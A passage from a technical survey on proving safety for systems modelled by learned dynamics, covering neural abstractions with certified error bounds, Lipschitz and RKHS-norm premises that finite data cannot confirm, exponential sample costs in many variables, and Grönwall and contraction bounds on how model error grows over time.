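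| Study | Model and number of state variables | Horizon | Running time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Nonlinear spiral neural ODE, 2 | 10 s | 46–47 s | Deterministic |
| Gruenbacher and colleagues | Learned oscillating network, 16 | 2 s | Depends on the tightness chosen | Statistical |
| Sayed and colleagues | Nonlinear spiral neural ODE, 2 | 1 s | 0.66 s | Deterministic |
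| Sayed and colleagues | Fixed-point neural ODE, 5 | 2 s | 0.83 s | Deterministic |
| Shen and Chou | Hand-written equations for six drones, 72 | 2 s | 0.20 s | Deterministic |

The studies used different machines, so only large differences in their running times mean much. Even so, the main obstacles for small models are now how tight the enclosures are and how long they stay tight, rather than speed.

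Some recent work tries to avoid these limits by changing the model. Shen and Chou penalized large enclosures during training, which gave much tighter enclosures but slightly worse predictions. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds the corner property into the network's architecture, so that two evaluations bound its output over a whole box. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) trains a neural ODE together with an invariant set, a region that the model's trajectories never leave as long as the inputs stay within a certified range. This guarantee has no time horizon, and proving it doesn't require stepping through time.

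All of this makes a model easier to verify, but not more faithful to the real system. A training penalty on large enclosures could in principle favour a model whose trajectories spread out less than the real system's. Shen and Chou partly checked for this by running sampled states through the true dynamics and comparing the spread with their enclosures. They also used their planner on a real robot that pushes an object across a surface. These are good tests of the method under the conditions they tried. Shen and Chou state explicitly that the guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding calibrated bounds on model error.

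*SSP* (2026) does more to link the model to the physical machine. It uses a neural ODE to model a da Vinci surgical robot because the forces between needle and tissue are hard to derive from first principles. The method estimates the model's uncertainty and adds a constraint that keeps the robot in the region the training data came from. According to *SSP*, few studies have quantified the uncertainty of neural ODEs.

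### Neural abstractions: a certified error bound

In one line of work, the link between a network and the system it imitates is itself a theorem. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, begin with a known equation, dx/dt = f(x), and train a network N to imitate f at sampled states. A solver then searches a whole region X for a state where

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε.

If the solver finds a state in X where the error exceeds ε, the training procedure adds that state and some of its neighbours to the training data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that there is no such state, the error is at most ε everywhere in X, including at states that nobody sampled.

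The verifier then works with an enlarged model,

dx/dt = N(x) + d,  ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the disturbance d can take any value within its limit at any moment. To see why this is enough, take any trajectory of the true equation inside X and define d as f(x) − N(x) along it. This d never exceeds ε, so the true trajectory is also a trajectory of the enlarged model. If no trajectory of the enlarged model reaches the unsafe set, then no true trajectory within X does either.

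This satisfies the error premise of the transfer argument in a slightly different form. The verifier includes the error in the model from the start, and the reachable set grows to allow for it. This replaces the separate step of comparing the reachable set's margin with a mismatch bound.

Abate and colleagues replace a known equation with a neural network approximation because a network built from simple on-off units divides the state space into regions with linear equations, which efficient tools can analyze. They tested six benchmarks with horizons between 1 and 2 time units. Flow* was faster than the neural abstractions on a jet engine model (1.3 seconds against 215) and a steam governor (62 against 219). On a third model, Flow*'s error grew too large before the horizon, while the neural abstraction gave a proof in 308 seconds. The neural abstractions also took 19 to 59 seconds to verify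 a water tank and two other models with extremely steep rates of change, and Flow* produced no result for any of the three.

The models in these tests had few variables, and certifying the error took most of the computing time. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) replaced the solver with a faster procedure and certified systems with up to seven variables.

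The same approach works when the network approximates a known controller. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) starts with a controller that chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem. A network imitates this controller, and an interval method bounds the system's trajectories under the network. The result extends to the original controller because the distance between its trajectories and the network's is also bounded.

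In all these cases, "the true system" means a set of equations, not a physical machine. Abate and colleagues still closed one gap completely, and Mathiesen and colleagues' procedure shows which information made that possible.

Their procedure divides the region into small boxes. With one state variable, a box with centre c and half-width δ satisfies

|f(x) − f(c) − f′(c)(x − c)| ≤ Mδ²/2,

where f′ is the slope of f and M is an upper limit on how sharply that slope changes anywhere in the box. This traps f between two parallel straight lines. A network verifier then checks whether N stays within ε of everything between the lines. If it finds a possible violation, the program evaluates f at that state to see whether the violation is genuine, and splits the box if it isn't.

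Without the equation, an engineer has only measurements. A measurement at c gives an estimate of f(c), and nearby measurements give a rough estimate of the slope. The engineer can also test a suspected violation by bringing the machine to the state where it would occur, if that is safe. But the measurements do not give M, because M must hold at every point in the box and most of those points are unmeasured.

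For a half-width of 0.1, M = 2 puts f within 0.01 of the straight-line estimate, while M = 200 allows a difference of 1. The data may not be enough to distinguish these cases, just as they were not enough to distinguish the two smooth systems that Huang and colleagues constructed.

Mathiesen and colleagues note that their method strictly needs only linear functions that are guaranteed to bound f from above and below on each box, not f itself or its derivatives. A computer can derive these functions if f is a formula, but if f is a physical machine known only through data, they have to come from a regularity premise, an assumption about how irregularly the machine can behave between measured points.

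## Bounding model error from finite data

Suppose an engineer has measured how fast the temperature of a vessel changes at 60, 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70 degrees, and a learned model reproduces all six readings exactly. Bounding the model's error at 65 degrees also requires a limit on how much the true rate can vary between the measured temperatures, and the readings alone don't provide one.

### A bump between the measurements

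Let f(x) be the vessel's true rate of change at temperature x, and N(x) the model's. Pick a height H and a half-width w smaller than 1 degree, and add this function to f:

H · max(0, 1 − |x − 65|/w).

The bump is a triangle that reaches H at 65 degrees and falls to zero at a distance w on either side. The nearest readings are at 64 and 66 degrees, so a vessel with the bump gives the same six readings as a vessel without it. But their rates at 65 degrees differ by H, which can be any number, so no calculation that uses only the readings can bound the model's error there.

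As with Huang and colleagues' two systems, assuming smoothness doesn't help, because rounding off the bump's corners makes it smooth. Extra readings don't help, because a narrower bump still fits in the gaps between them. Recording continuous trajectories doesn't help either once a system has two or more state variables, because a finite number of curves leaves open areas between them.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, survey the mathematics of reconstructing a function from samples, where such bumps are called fooling functions. A function that is zero at every sample produces the same data as its negative, so any method, including any way of training a network, returns the same answer for both. For at least one of them, that answer is wrong by at least the function's height. Statisticians have the same problem when they draw a confidence band around an estimated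 curve. According to *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves*, there is usually no informative band that works for arbitrary curves, so they must first restrict the curve, for instance by limiting one of its derivatives.

Such a restriction is a regularity premise. The bump above has slope H/w. If the error's slope can't exceed 0.05, a bump that fits between 64 and 66 degrees can be at most 0.05 high.

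### The nearest-sample bound

Write e(x) = f(x) − N(x) for the model error, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of e, so that the error changes by at most L times the distance between two states. For any state x and any sample xᵢ,

e(x) = e(xᵢ) + [e(x) − e(xᵢ)],

and the triangle inequality gives

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(xᵢ)‖ + L‖x − xᵢ‖.

The error at x is at most the error at the nearest sample plus L times the distance to it. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, extend this to a whole region. If no sample has an error above e₀, and no point of the region is further than h from a sample, then the error is at most

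ε = e₀ + Lh

throughout the region. In their one-variable illustration e₀ is 0.116, L is 0.192 and h is 0.363, which gives an ε of 0.186.

For the vessel, suppose the model's error at each reading is now up to 0.1 degrees per minute, and L is 0.05 (degrees per minute, per degree). At 65 degrees, 1 degree from the nearest reading, the bound is 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15 degrees per minute. At 78 degrees, 8 degrees beyond the last reading, it is 0.1 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.5 degrees per minute. If the readings can be off by up to 0.02, the engineer adds 0.02 to both bounds. These bounds apply to the error in the rate of change. The error in the predicted temperature also depends on how long the model runs.

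No method can improve on this bound without more samples or stronger assumptions. The function L times the distance to the nearest sample satisfies the Lipschitz assumption and is zero at every sample, so it is a fooling function. Krieg and Ullrich use it to show that the bound is the best possible for Lipschitz functions.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the model error, which helps somewhat because L can be small even when the true system changes steeply, if the model changes equally steeply in the same places. In the worst case the slopes add up, so L is at most the Lipschitz constant of the true system plus that of the network. Engineers can compute an upper bound on the network's constant from its weights, although the method that gives tight bounds didn't scale to the networks Knuth and colleagues used. The true system's constant is a property of the physical machine, so they can't compute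 it from the weights.

### Data can refute a constant but not confirm it

Two observations can refute a proposed Lipschitz constant L. If the model's error is 0.1 at 60 degrees and 0.4 at 64, the slope between them is 0.3/4 = 0.075, so L can't be 0.05. Measurement noise makes refutation harder. If each error could be off by 0.05, the true difference might be only 0.2, which gives a slope of 0.05, so the two observations no longer rule out L = 0.05.

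Confirmation would require the slope between every pair of states, including pairs that nobody measured. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies this problem for noisy simulation outputs and points out that data from only some of the points cannot give an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, because the constant is a maximum over all of them. The data do give a lower limit, at any chosen level of confidence, and Keslin proves that this limit approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. But an engineer with a particular data set can't tell from this proof how far the limit still is below the true constant.

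The same one-sidedness applies to quantities other than slopes. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes a general procedure for finding a lower bound on a quantity that depends on an unknown probability distribution. The procedure searches all the distributions compatible with the data for the smallest value of the quantity. With the chosen confidence, the true value is at least that large.

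How far below the truth an estimate can be depends on how local the steepest part is. As *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) observes, one pair of points can push the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is almost flat everywhere else. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) works out a worst case in which the function is steepest at a single point. To find that slope, two random samples must land close to the point, on opposite sides of it and roughly in line with the steepest direction. The chance that n samples fail to do so is at most

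3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where d is the number of variables, δ is the tolerance and κ is a constant that depends on d. With a tolerance of 0.1, the power of δ is a thousandth for two variables and one hundred-billionth for six, so the number of samples needed to make the formula useful rises accordingly.

### Estimating the constant from extreme slopes

Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to try to bound the error's Lipschitz constant, which may exceed the largest observed slope. Their program draws many batches of random pairs of points and records the largest slope of the error in each batch. As the batches get larger, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three standard shapes. If that shape is the reverse Weibull distribution, it has a finite upper end, which is the Lipschitz constant. The program fits this distribution to the maxima, runs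 a goodness-of-fit test, and adds an allowance for the uncertainty of the fit. The result is supposed to exceed the true constant with a chosen probability, 97.5% in the experiments. Because the method needs three such constants, the overall figure is 0.975³, or about 93%.

The paper acknowledges that this probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Finite batches can miss the bump entirely. If the bump occupies one millionth of the region, a thousand random points, the number used to estimate the constant in the paper's two-variable example, will all miss it 99.9% of the time. The largest sampled slopes then come from the rest of the function, the distribution fits them well, and the goodness-of-fit test passes. The test checks only how well the distribution fits the sampled slopes, so it can't rule out steeper slopes elsewhere.

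The bounds held in every test. The researchers planned motions with a learned model and used a feedback controller to correct the path at each step, which should keep the system within ε of the plan. For the two-variable system, ε was 0.215 and the worst deviation in 70 runs was 0.199. For a six-variable quadrotor, ε was 0.134 and the worst deviation was about 0.01. For a seven-joint robot arm moving around a table, they were 0.111 and 0.107. But the "true" systems were two sets of smooth equations and a physics simulator. The results are good evidence that the method works on systems as regular as it assumes, but they don't show whether a machine in a factory is that regular.

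### Norm bounds for Gaussian processes

Many safe-learning methods use Gaussian processes instead of neural networks. Such a model gives a prediction μ(x) at every point, along with a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near the data and grows away from it. The associated guarantee has the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x,

with a chosen probability. The factor β is the sum of a term for measurement noise and an upper limit on the norm of f. This norm comes from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a collection of functions fixed by the kernel, which is the formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. For the usual kernels the norm acts as a kind of energy and is large for functions that vary a lot over short distances. A limit on it therefore excludes tall, narrow bumps, as a limit on the slope does.

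In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when the limit is wrong. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that improves a machine's settings by trial while avoiding any that might be unsafe. Published implementations usually set β to 2, 3 or 4 without calculating it. On a test function that Fiedler and colleagues generated, setting β to 2 led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. No runs had unsafe trials when they calculated β from the function's true norm, but 1,338 did when they used an understated norm of 2.5, although the guarantee nominally allowed about 100.

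In practice nobody knows the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. Choosing a very large number to be safe makes the uncertainty so wide that the algorithm can't find any new setting to try, and engineers have no intuition for which values of the norm are large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the criticism for control engineering.

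Two replies estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) over-estimates the norm from samples and proves safety for an algorithm that uses the estimate. Finite data alone can't give an upper bound on the norm, so such a proof also needs an assumption relating the samples to the unsampled parts of the function.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates a function's RKHS norm from samples. The method computes the smallest norm of any function that passes through the samples, which never exceeds the true norm and rises as the samples get denser. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the gap between the two norms shrinks like a power of the spacing between samples, so the researchers fit a curve to the rising values and extrapolate to zero spacing.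 A second version of the method is intended to give an upper bound on the norm.

The estimates were very accurate on simple test functions with up to 513 samples on a line. For sin(2πx) with one kernel, the two versions of the estimate gave 21.190 and 21.288, and the true norm was 21.192. With another kernel, the supposed upper bound for the same function was 4.49873, just below the true norm of 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible in practice, but it means the number is an estimate, not a bound. The researchers call the method "to some extent heuristic" on finite samples. A smooth bump that fit between two neighboring samples would leave every number in the calculation unchanged.

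Their method also needs noise-free readings on a dense grid, taken without risk. Those conditions are realistic when engineers want to replace a known but slow controller with a fast copy. The researchers tested the method this way on a simulated chemical reactor, but engineers can't take such readings from a physical one.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop the norm from the safety argument and use a Lipschitz constant and a limit E on the noise. If a setting xᵢ gave the reading yᵢ, and readings below a threshold c are unsafe, a new setting x is safe whenever

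yᵢ − E − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ c.

This is the nearest-sample bound applied directly to f. Fiedler and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is easier to judge because it measures how sensitive a machine is to its settings, which engineers often know. In their SafeOpt experiments, they could compute the constant by taking the steepest slope of their own test function on a fine grid and adding 10%, but for a real machine it has to come from another source.

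### Bounds from physics, and the problem of contact

Physics can often supply it. Suppose the vessel loses at most 200 watts for each degree that it is warmer than the room, and it takes 400,000 joules to warm it by one degree. Its rate of change then varies by at most

200/400,000 = 0.0005 per second = 0.03 per minute

for each degree. If the learned model's own slope is at most 0.02, the error has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.05, the value used above. This number doesn't come from temperature readings, so the bump argument doesn't touch it. It rests on the insulation, the wall area and the mass of the contents, which someone can check separately. A heat-producing reaction in the vessel would add its own slope, which increases with temperature, so the engineer would have to bound that as well, at the hottest state in the region.

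The nearest-sample bound doesn't apply across a jump in the rate of change, which can occur when a system switches. For example, a relief valve might open at 77 degrees and lower the rate by 2 degrees per minute. Readings at 76.5 and 77.5 degrees then give a slope of about 2, and readings at 76.99 and 77.01 give about 100. The slope grows without limit as the readings get closer to 77 from both sides, so the rate has no finite Lipschitz constant there. An engineer who measures near 77 will notice that something is wrong, but if the readings stop at 70, a Lipschitz constant of 0.05 will still look physically sound.

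Contact is similar. A real wall gives way a little, so a cart that runs into it has a finite Lipschitz constant in principle. With a stiffness of a million newtons per metre and a 1-kilogram cart, the acceleration changes by a million metres per second squared for each metre of travel into the wall. One millimetre from the nearest sample, the bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it allows an error of 1,000 metres per second squared, about a hundred times the acceleration of gravity. A perfectly rigid wall is worse, because it changes the cart's velocity instantly, which no vector field can do.

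If the engineer knows where the jumps are, they can split the state space there, in this case at 77 degrees, use a separate constant on each side, and compare each state only with samples from its own side. If they know that a valve exists but not where it opens, they can still get a valid error bound by adding 2 degrees per minute wherever it might open, though this makes the bound much looser there. Both remedies require a complete list of the things that can switch or collide.

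The laws of physics don't provide that list. In Aguilar Martín's cart experiment, mechanics would give a correct and quite small constant for a cart on an empty track, but the track wasn't empty. So the physical reply works to the extent that someone can vouch for the surroundings. For a vessel in a plant, engineers can check the surroundings by reading the piping diagram and inspecting the valves, without driving the system into the dangerous state. This is much harder for a robot in a stranger's house.

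### What each extra variable costs

Even with a correct Lipschitz constant L, bounding the model's error may require an impossible number of samples. Suppose each of the d state variables is scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that the states fill a unit cube, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. If L is 1 and the gaps between samples may add at most 0.05 to the error, every state must be within 0.05 of a sample.

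With this distance, the states within 0.05 of a sample form a small cube with sides of 0.1 and volume 0.1ᵈ. The volumes of the small cubes must add up to at least 1, so there must be at least 10ᵈ of them, and a grid with ten samples along each axis uses exactly that many. That is 100 samples for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. At one measurement per second, sampling six variables takes about 12 days and sampling twelve takes more than 30,000 years.

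For a permitted gap error g, the general count is about

(L/2g)ᵈ.

With twelve variables, halving the permitted error or doubling the constant multiplies the number of grid points needed by 2¹², or 4,096. Control inputs count as variables too. Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor has six state variables and six controls, so their 9 million training samples would make a grid with fewer than four points along each axis.

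Arranging the samples differently can't reduce the number required, because the volume argument covers every arrangement. Using Euclidean distance can't reduce it either, because that allows more functions for the same L. Krieg and Ullrich add that choosing each sample based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case for their basic Lipschitz example and many other problems.

They also show that guaranteeing even the average value of such a function to within 0.05 takes at least 2.5ᵈ samples, about 60,000 for twelve variables. Random sampling avoids this exponential growth for averages, but it gives a typical error instead of a guaranteed one. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, however many variables there are. This explains why a model's average test error can be measured with relatively few samples in any dimension. For the worst error over a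 whole region, the number of random samples needed often still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Ways around the cost

Each known way to avoid this requirement adds an assumption. The table shows an example of each for twelve variables, with the same permitted gap error of 0.05.

| Approach | Added premise | Samples needed | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lipschitz constant of 1 | 1 trillion | Two errors that differ by more than their distance |
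| Higher smoothness | The error's curvature is at most 1 in every direction | 4,096, each with all its slopes | Slopes that change too much between two samples |
| Known physics | The unknown part depends on one known variable | 10 | Leftover error that varies with another variable |
| Sparse interactions | Each rate depends on two known variables | 1,200 | A rate that responds to a third variable |
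| Low-dimensional structure | The twelve parts are interchangeable | 293,930 | Two parts that behave differently when swapped |
| Covering only the region visited | The state stays within 0.02 of a path of length 1 | 17 | A measured state further away |

**Higher smoothness.** If the engineer measures slopes as well as values, Mathiesen and colleagues' error bound at a distance δ from a sample is Mδ²/2. With a curvature limit M of 1, each sample covers a radius of 0.31 instead of 0.05, so two samples along each axis are enough. This reduces the total from a trillion samples to 4,096, but the total still doubles with each added variable.

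Requiring functions to be even smoother does not necessarily avoid the doubling, as Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) proved in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable*. Krieg and Ullrich sketch the argument under the extremely strict premise that derivatives of every order are at most 1. They group the variables into pairs and consider functions built by multiplying and adding the sums x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on, with each sum appearing at most once in a product. The d/2 pairs give 2^(d/2) possible products, each with an adjustable coefficient. Requiring the function to be zero at a sample gives one linear equation for the coefficients. If there are fewer samples than coefficients, some function in this family is therefore zero at every sample but reaches 1 or −1 elsewhere.

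The pairs keep the derivatives small because each sum runs from 0 to 2, and a straight line that stays between −1 and 1 over an interval of length 2 can't be steeper than 1. For two variables and a single sample in the middle of the square, the fooling function is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It is linear, with value 0 at the sample and 1 at the corner (1, 1).

This lower limit is only 64 samples for twelve variables, so the theorem is no obstacle to modelling a pump, but it rises to about 10¹⁵ for a hundred variables. In an earlier paper, *Multivariate Approximation of Smooth Functions* (2008), Novak and Woźniakowski warn that approximation methods are usually judged by how fast their error eventually falls as samples accumulate, and that this rate can be excellent even when a problem is intractable in this sense. The result depends on the definition of smoothness. Krieg and Ullrich describe another class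 of infinitely smooth functions for which the number of samples needed doesn't grow exponentially with the number of variables, and they reject the general claim that smoothness doesn't help.

Smoothness assumptions are also harder to test than a Lipschitz constant, because measurement noise affects estimated slopes more than values, and estimated curvature even more. Any contact or switching makes the smoothness assumption false.

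**Known physics.** An engineer who trusts the equations of motion for everything except friction has to learn only friction, which is a one-dimensional problem if friction depends only on speed. Knuth and colleagues did a milder version of this for the quadrotor, assuming that it stays where it is when the controls are zero and learning only the effect of the controls. Partial knowledge helps even when it removes no variables. If the known equations account for half of the steepest slope, L falls by half and the twelve-variable count falls by a factor of 4,096.

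The premise fails if the known part is wrong or if the unknown part depends on something the engineer left out, such as bearing temperature. An experiment that varies the temperature would reveal this omission, but only if someone thinks to run it.

**Sparse interactions.** In many engineered systems, each part responds only to its neighbours. If each of the twelve rates depends on only two variables, and we know which two, then estimating each rate is a two-dimensional problem that needs 100 samples, or 1,200 for all twelve. Krieg and Ullrich report similar results for sums of terms that each involve a few variables. Under suitable conditions, the number of samples needed for these functions grows only polynomially with d. They also cover functions that depend on every variable, but only very weakly on most of them.

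The test here is to change a third variable and check that the rate stays the same. It can miss an interaction that appears only in one corner of the state space, such as two pumps that affect each other only when both are near full power. That interaction is a bump in more variables, and finding it by blind search takes as much work as before.

**Low-dimensional structure.** If the twelve parts are identical, exchanging two of them only exchanges their rates. Samples that differ only in the order of the parts are then redundant, and the trillion grid points reduce to 293,930. A function might also depend only on a single weighted sum of its variables, in which case the engineer has to find the weights and then learn a function of one variable. Both structures are plausible for some machines and false for others. One worn bearing is enough to break the symmetry, but swapping the parts would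 be a fairly direct test for it.

People often use a similar name for a different observation, that the recorded states all lie close to a low-dimensional surface. This describes where the data are but does not limit how the system behaves away from the surface, so it helps only if the system stays near it.

A machine that repeats one task visits only a tiny part of its state space, so the samples only need to cover that part. Suppose its states stay within 0.02 of a path of length 1. If samples are spaced 0.06 apart along the path, every point on the path is within 0.03 of a sample, and every state is within 0.05. Seventeen samples are enough, however many variables the state has.

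Knuth and colleagues applied this to a robot arm with seven joint angles and seven controls, for which a full grid would have 10¹⁴ points. For a test without obstacles, they used 2,475 training samples, taken from expert motions and small random variations on them, and 275 more to estimate the constants. They define a trusted region as everything within a certain distance of selected training samples. The planner accepts a step only if it lies at least ε inside the region's edge. The true next state is within ε of the predicted one, so it can't leave the region.

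The restriction reduced the average largest deviation from the plan from 0.09 to 0.01 for the arm and from 10.6 to 0.003 for the quadrotor. The proof that a controller can hold the system to its plan also requires at least as many controls as state variables, which rules out most vehicles.

Staying in the region is the only premise in the table that a machine can check continuously while it runs, by comparing its measured state with the stored samples. But the proof that it will stay there uses ε, which depends on the Lipschitz constant inside the region, so the proof still needs the regularity premise even though the region is now small enough to sample. If an unexpected push takes the arm outside the region, a monitor can detect this immediately, but the model's error is no longer bounded from then on, and any backup controller has to bring the arm to rest without relying on the model's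 predictions.

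## How model error grows over time

The bounds in the previous section limit the error in a rate of change. But the transfer argument needs a mismatch bound, a limit on how far apart the true state and the model's state can be at a given time. Small errors in the rate of change accumulate, and in many systems the two paths separate faster as they get further apart.

### The Grönwall bound

Let f be the true vector field and N the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than e. From here on, L is a Lipschitz constant of N itself, not of the model error. Both systems start in the same state. At a later time the true state is x, the model's state is z, and the distance between them is r. The difference between their rates of change splits into two parts:

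f(x) − N(z) = [f(x) − N(x)] + [N(x) − N(z)].

The first bracket is the model error at x, which is at most e. The second compares the network's output at two states a distance r apart, so it is at most Lr. Together they give

dr/dt ≤ e + Lr.

Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, turns this into a mismatch bound:

r(t) ≤ (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

With e = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is about 0.032 at t = 1, 2.0 at t = 3 and 110 at t = 5. If the safety margin is 0.1, the guarantee lasts until the bound reaches 0.1, at

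t = ln(1 + 0.1 × 2/0.01)/2 = ln(21)/2 ≈ 1.5.

Making the model ten times as accurate extends the guarantee only to about t = 2.65, and each further tenfold improvement adds about 1.15. Making the margin ten times as wide has the same effect, because only the ratio of margin to error matters. For the guarantee to last until t = 10, e would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the noise of ordinary sensors.

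The difference can also be split into [f(x) − f(z)] + [f(z) − N(z)]. The error bound then has to hold only at states on the model's own path, which the verifier has already enclosed. But L becomes the Lipschitz constant of the true system, so the proof needs another regularity assumption. With the original split, engineers can compute L from the network, but e has to hold wherever the real system goes.

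The error bound e only needs to hold within a tube around the model's path. The true state moves continuously, so it can't leave a tube of radius 0.1 before the mismatch between the true and modeled states reaches 0.1. Until then, e bounds the model's error at every state the system reaches.

Many learned models predict the next state directly instead of a rate of change. If each prediction is off by at most e and the model multiplies distances by at most Λ per step, the mismatch after k steps is at most

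e(Λᵏ − 1)/(Λ − 1).

With e = 0.001 and Λ = 1.1, this is about 1.2 after 50 steps.

### When the bound is tight

Suppose the true system is dx/dt = 2x and the model is dz/dt = 2z + 0.01. The model error is 0.01 everywhere and always in the same direction, and the system always stretches distances at the full rate L = 2. The mismatch therefore equals the Grönwall bound, including the 110 at t = 5, so no one can prove a tighter bound from e and L alone.

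With the sign reversed, the true system is dx/dt = −2x and the model is dz/dt = −2z + 0.01. The Lipschitz constant is still 2, because it depends only on the size of the slope. But the system now pulls all states towards zero, and the mismatch never exceeds 0.005. At t = 5 the Grönwall bound is about 22,000 times too large.

The bound is often pessimistic in less extreme ways. L is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, and a trajectory may spend little time where the slope is that steep. The model error may reverse direction over time, so that its effects partly cancel. The states may also be confined, as with a robot in a room 5 metres wide, where a mismatch of 110 metres is impossible. A pessimistic bound is still valid, but it exceeds the margin long before the real mismatch does.

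### Contracting systems

The logarithmic norm keeps the sign that the Lipschitz constant discards. For a matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above,

where I is the identity matrix. The expression I + hA describes what a short time step h does to small differences between states, so μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any difference can grow. If every difference shrinks, μ(A) is negative. For a vector field, A is the matrix of its partial derivatives at a state, and the relevant number is the largest μ(A) over all states. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, call this number the one-sided Lipschitz constant. With a single variable it is the largest slope, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope. For −2x they are −2 and 2.

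A system is contracting at rate c if its one-sided Lipschitz constant is −c, with c positive. Any two of its trajectories then approach each other at least as fast as exp(−ct). Davydov and Bullo give a bound for contracting systems under disturbances. If the disturbance is the model error, it becomes

r(t) ≤ (e/c)(1 − exp(−ct)).

New error adds at most e to the distance r per unit of time, while contraction removes at least cr, so r can't grow past e/c. With c = 1 and e = 0.01, r never exceeds 0.01. *Contractivity of the Method of Successive Approximations for Optimal Control* (2022) notes that the inequality behind this bound also holds for expanding systems, so the same formula applies whether c is positive or negative. The table uses e = 0.01 throughout.

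| One-sided Lipschitz constant | Bound at t = 1 | Bound at t = 3 | Bound at t = 5 | Horizon with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (expanding) | 0.032 | 2.0 | 110 | 1.5 |
| 0 (neither, as in a pure rotation) | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 10 |
| −1 (contracting) | 0.0063 | 0.0095 | 0.0099 | Unlimited |

A bounded mismatch can still be too large. The previous section used the vessel's maximum heat loss, 200 watts for each degree above room temperature, to limit how steeply its rate could change. Contraction depends on the minimum heat loss. If the vessel loses at least 160 watts per degree, temperature differences shrink at a rate of at least 0.024 per minute. With the model error of 0.15 degrees per minute found at 65 degrees, the mismatch then stays below 0.15/0.024, or 6.25 degrees, forever. But it is only guaranteed to stay within a margin of 2 degrees for about 16 minutes. Guaranteeing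 that margin permanently requires a model error below 0.048 degrees per minute. If a reaction in the vessel produces extra heat at a rate that rises by 0.05 degrees per minute for each degree, the heat loss no longer outweighs it. Temperature differences then grow, which is how thermal runaway begins.

The logarithmic norm also depends on how distance is measured. Take the system

dx/dt = −x + 10y,  dy/dt = −y.

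All trajectories of this system end at zero, but its logarithmic norm in ordinary distance is 4 because a small difference in y causes a much larger one in x before both shrink. If the distance weights differences in y ten times as much, the system contracts at a rate of 0.5. The same model error can then be up to ten times as large, so for e = 0.01 the bound that holds for all time is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This bound is not very pessimistic, since a constant error of 0.01 in dy/dt shifts x by 0.1.

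Davydov and Bullo argue that contraction is more widespread than people commonly think. They cite a result that any system with a locally exponentially stable resting state contracts, in a suitable measure of distance, throughout the region from which it returns to that state. But a system that contracts everywhere has only one resting state, so it can't describe a switch with two stable positions or a car that may pass an obstacle on either side.

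### Contraction through feedback

A controller can make an expanding system contract. Suppose the system is dx/dt = 2x + u, where u is a control input, and a planner has computed a path x\* with inputs u\*. The controller measures the state and applies

u = u\* − 3(x − x\*).

The distance from the plan then changes at a rate of 2 − 3 = −1 times its current value. With e = 0.01, the system stays within 0.01 of the plan, compared with a bound of 110 at t = 5 without feedback.

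This calculation assumes that the real motor does what the model predicts. If the motor delivers only 60% of each correction, the rate becomes 2 − 1.8 = +0.2, and deviations grow. If it delivers corrections in full but caps them at 1, the controller cannot correct a deviation above 0.5, because the system moves away from the plan faster than the motor can push it back. A proof of contraction for the real system must therefore bound the model's error in both the control response and the uncontrolled motion.

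*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) presents a method for systems with fewer controls than state variables, which Knuth and colleagues' earlier method excluded. One network learns the dynamics, and another learns a metric, a measure of distance that can vary from state to state, under which a controller makes trajectories of the learned dynamics converge. The planner accepts a path only if a tube around it avoids the obstacles and stays in a trusted region near the training data.

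As the system moves away from the plan, it also moves away from the data, so the tube has to allow for a growing error. If the error can change by up to K per unit of distance, contraction at rate c in the model guarantees a rate of only about c − K in the real system. For the 60% motor, the missing corrections amount to 1.2 times the deviation, so the guaranteed rate is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is expansion. Chou and colleagues' formula multiplies K by one factor for how unevenly the metric stretches space and by another for corrections that take the controls away from their recorded values.

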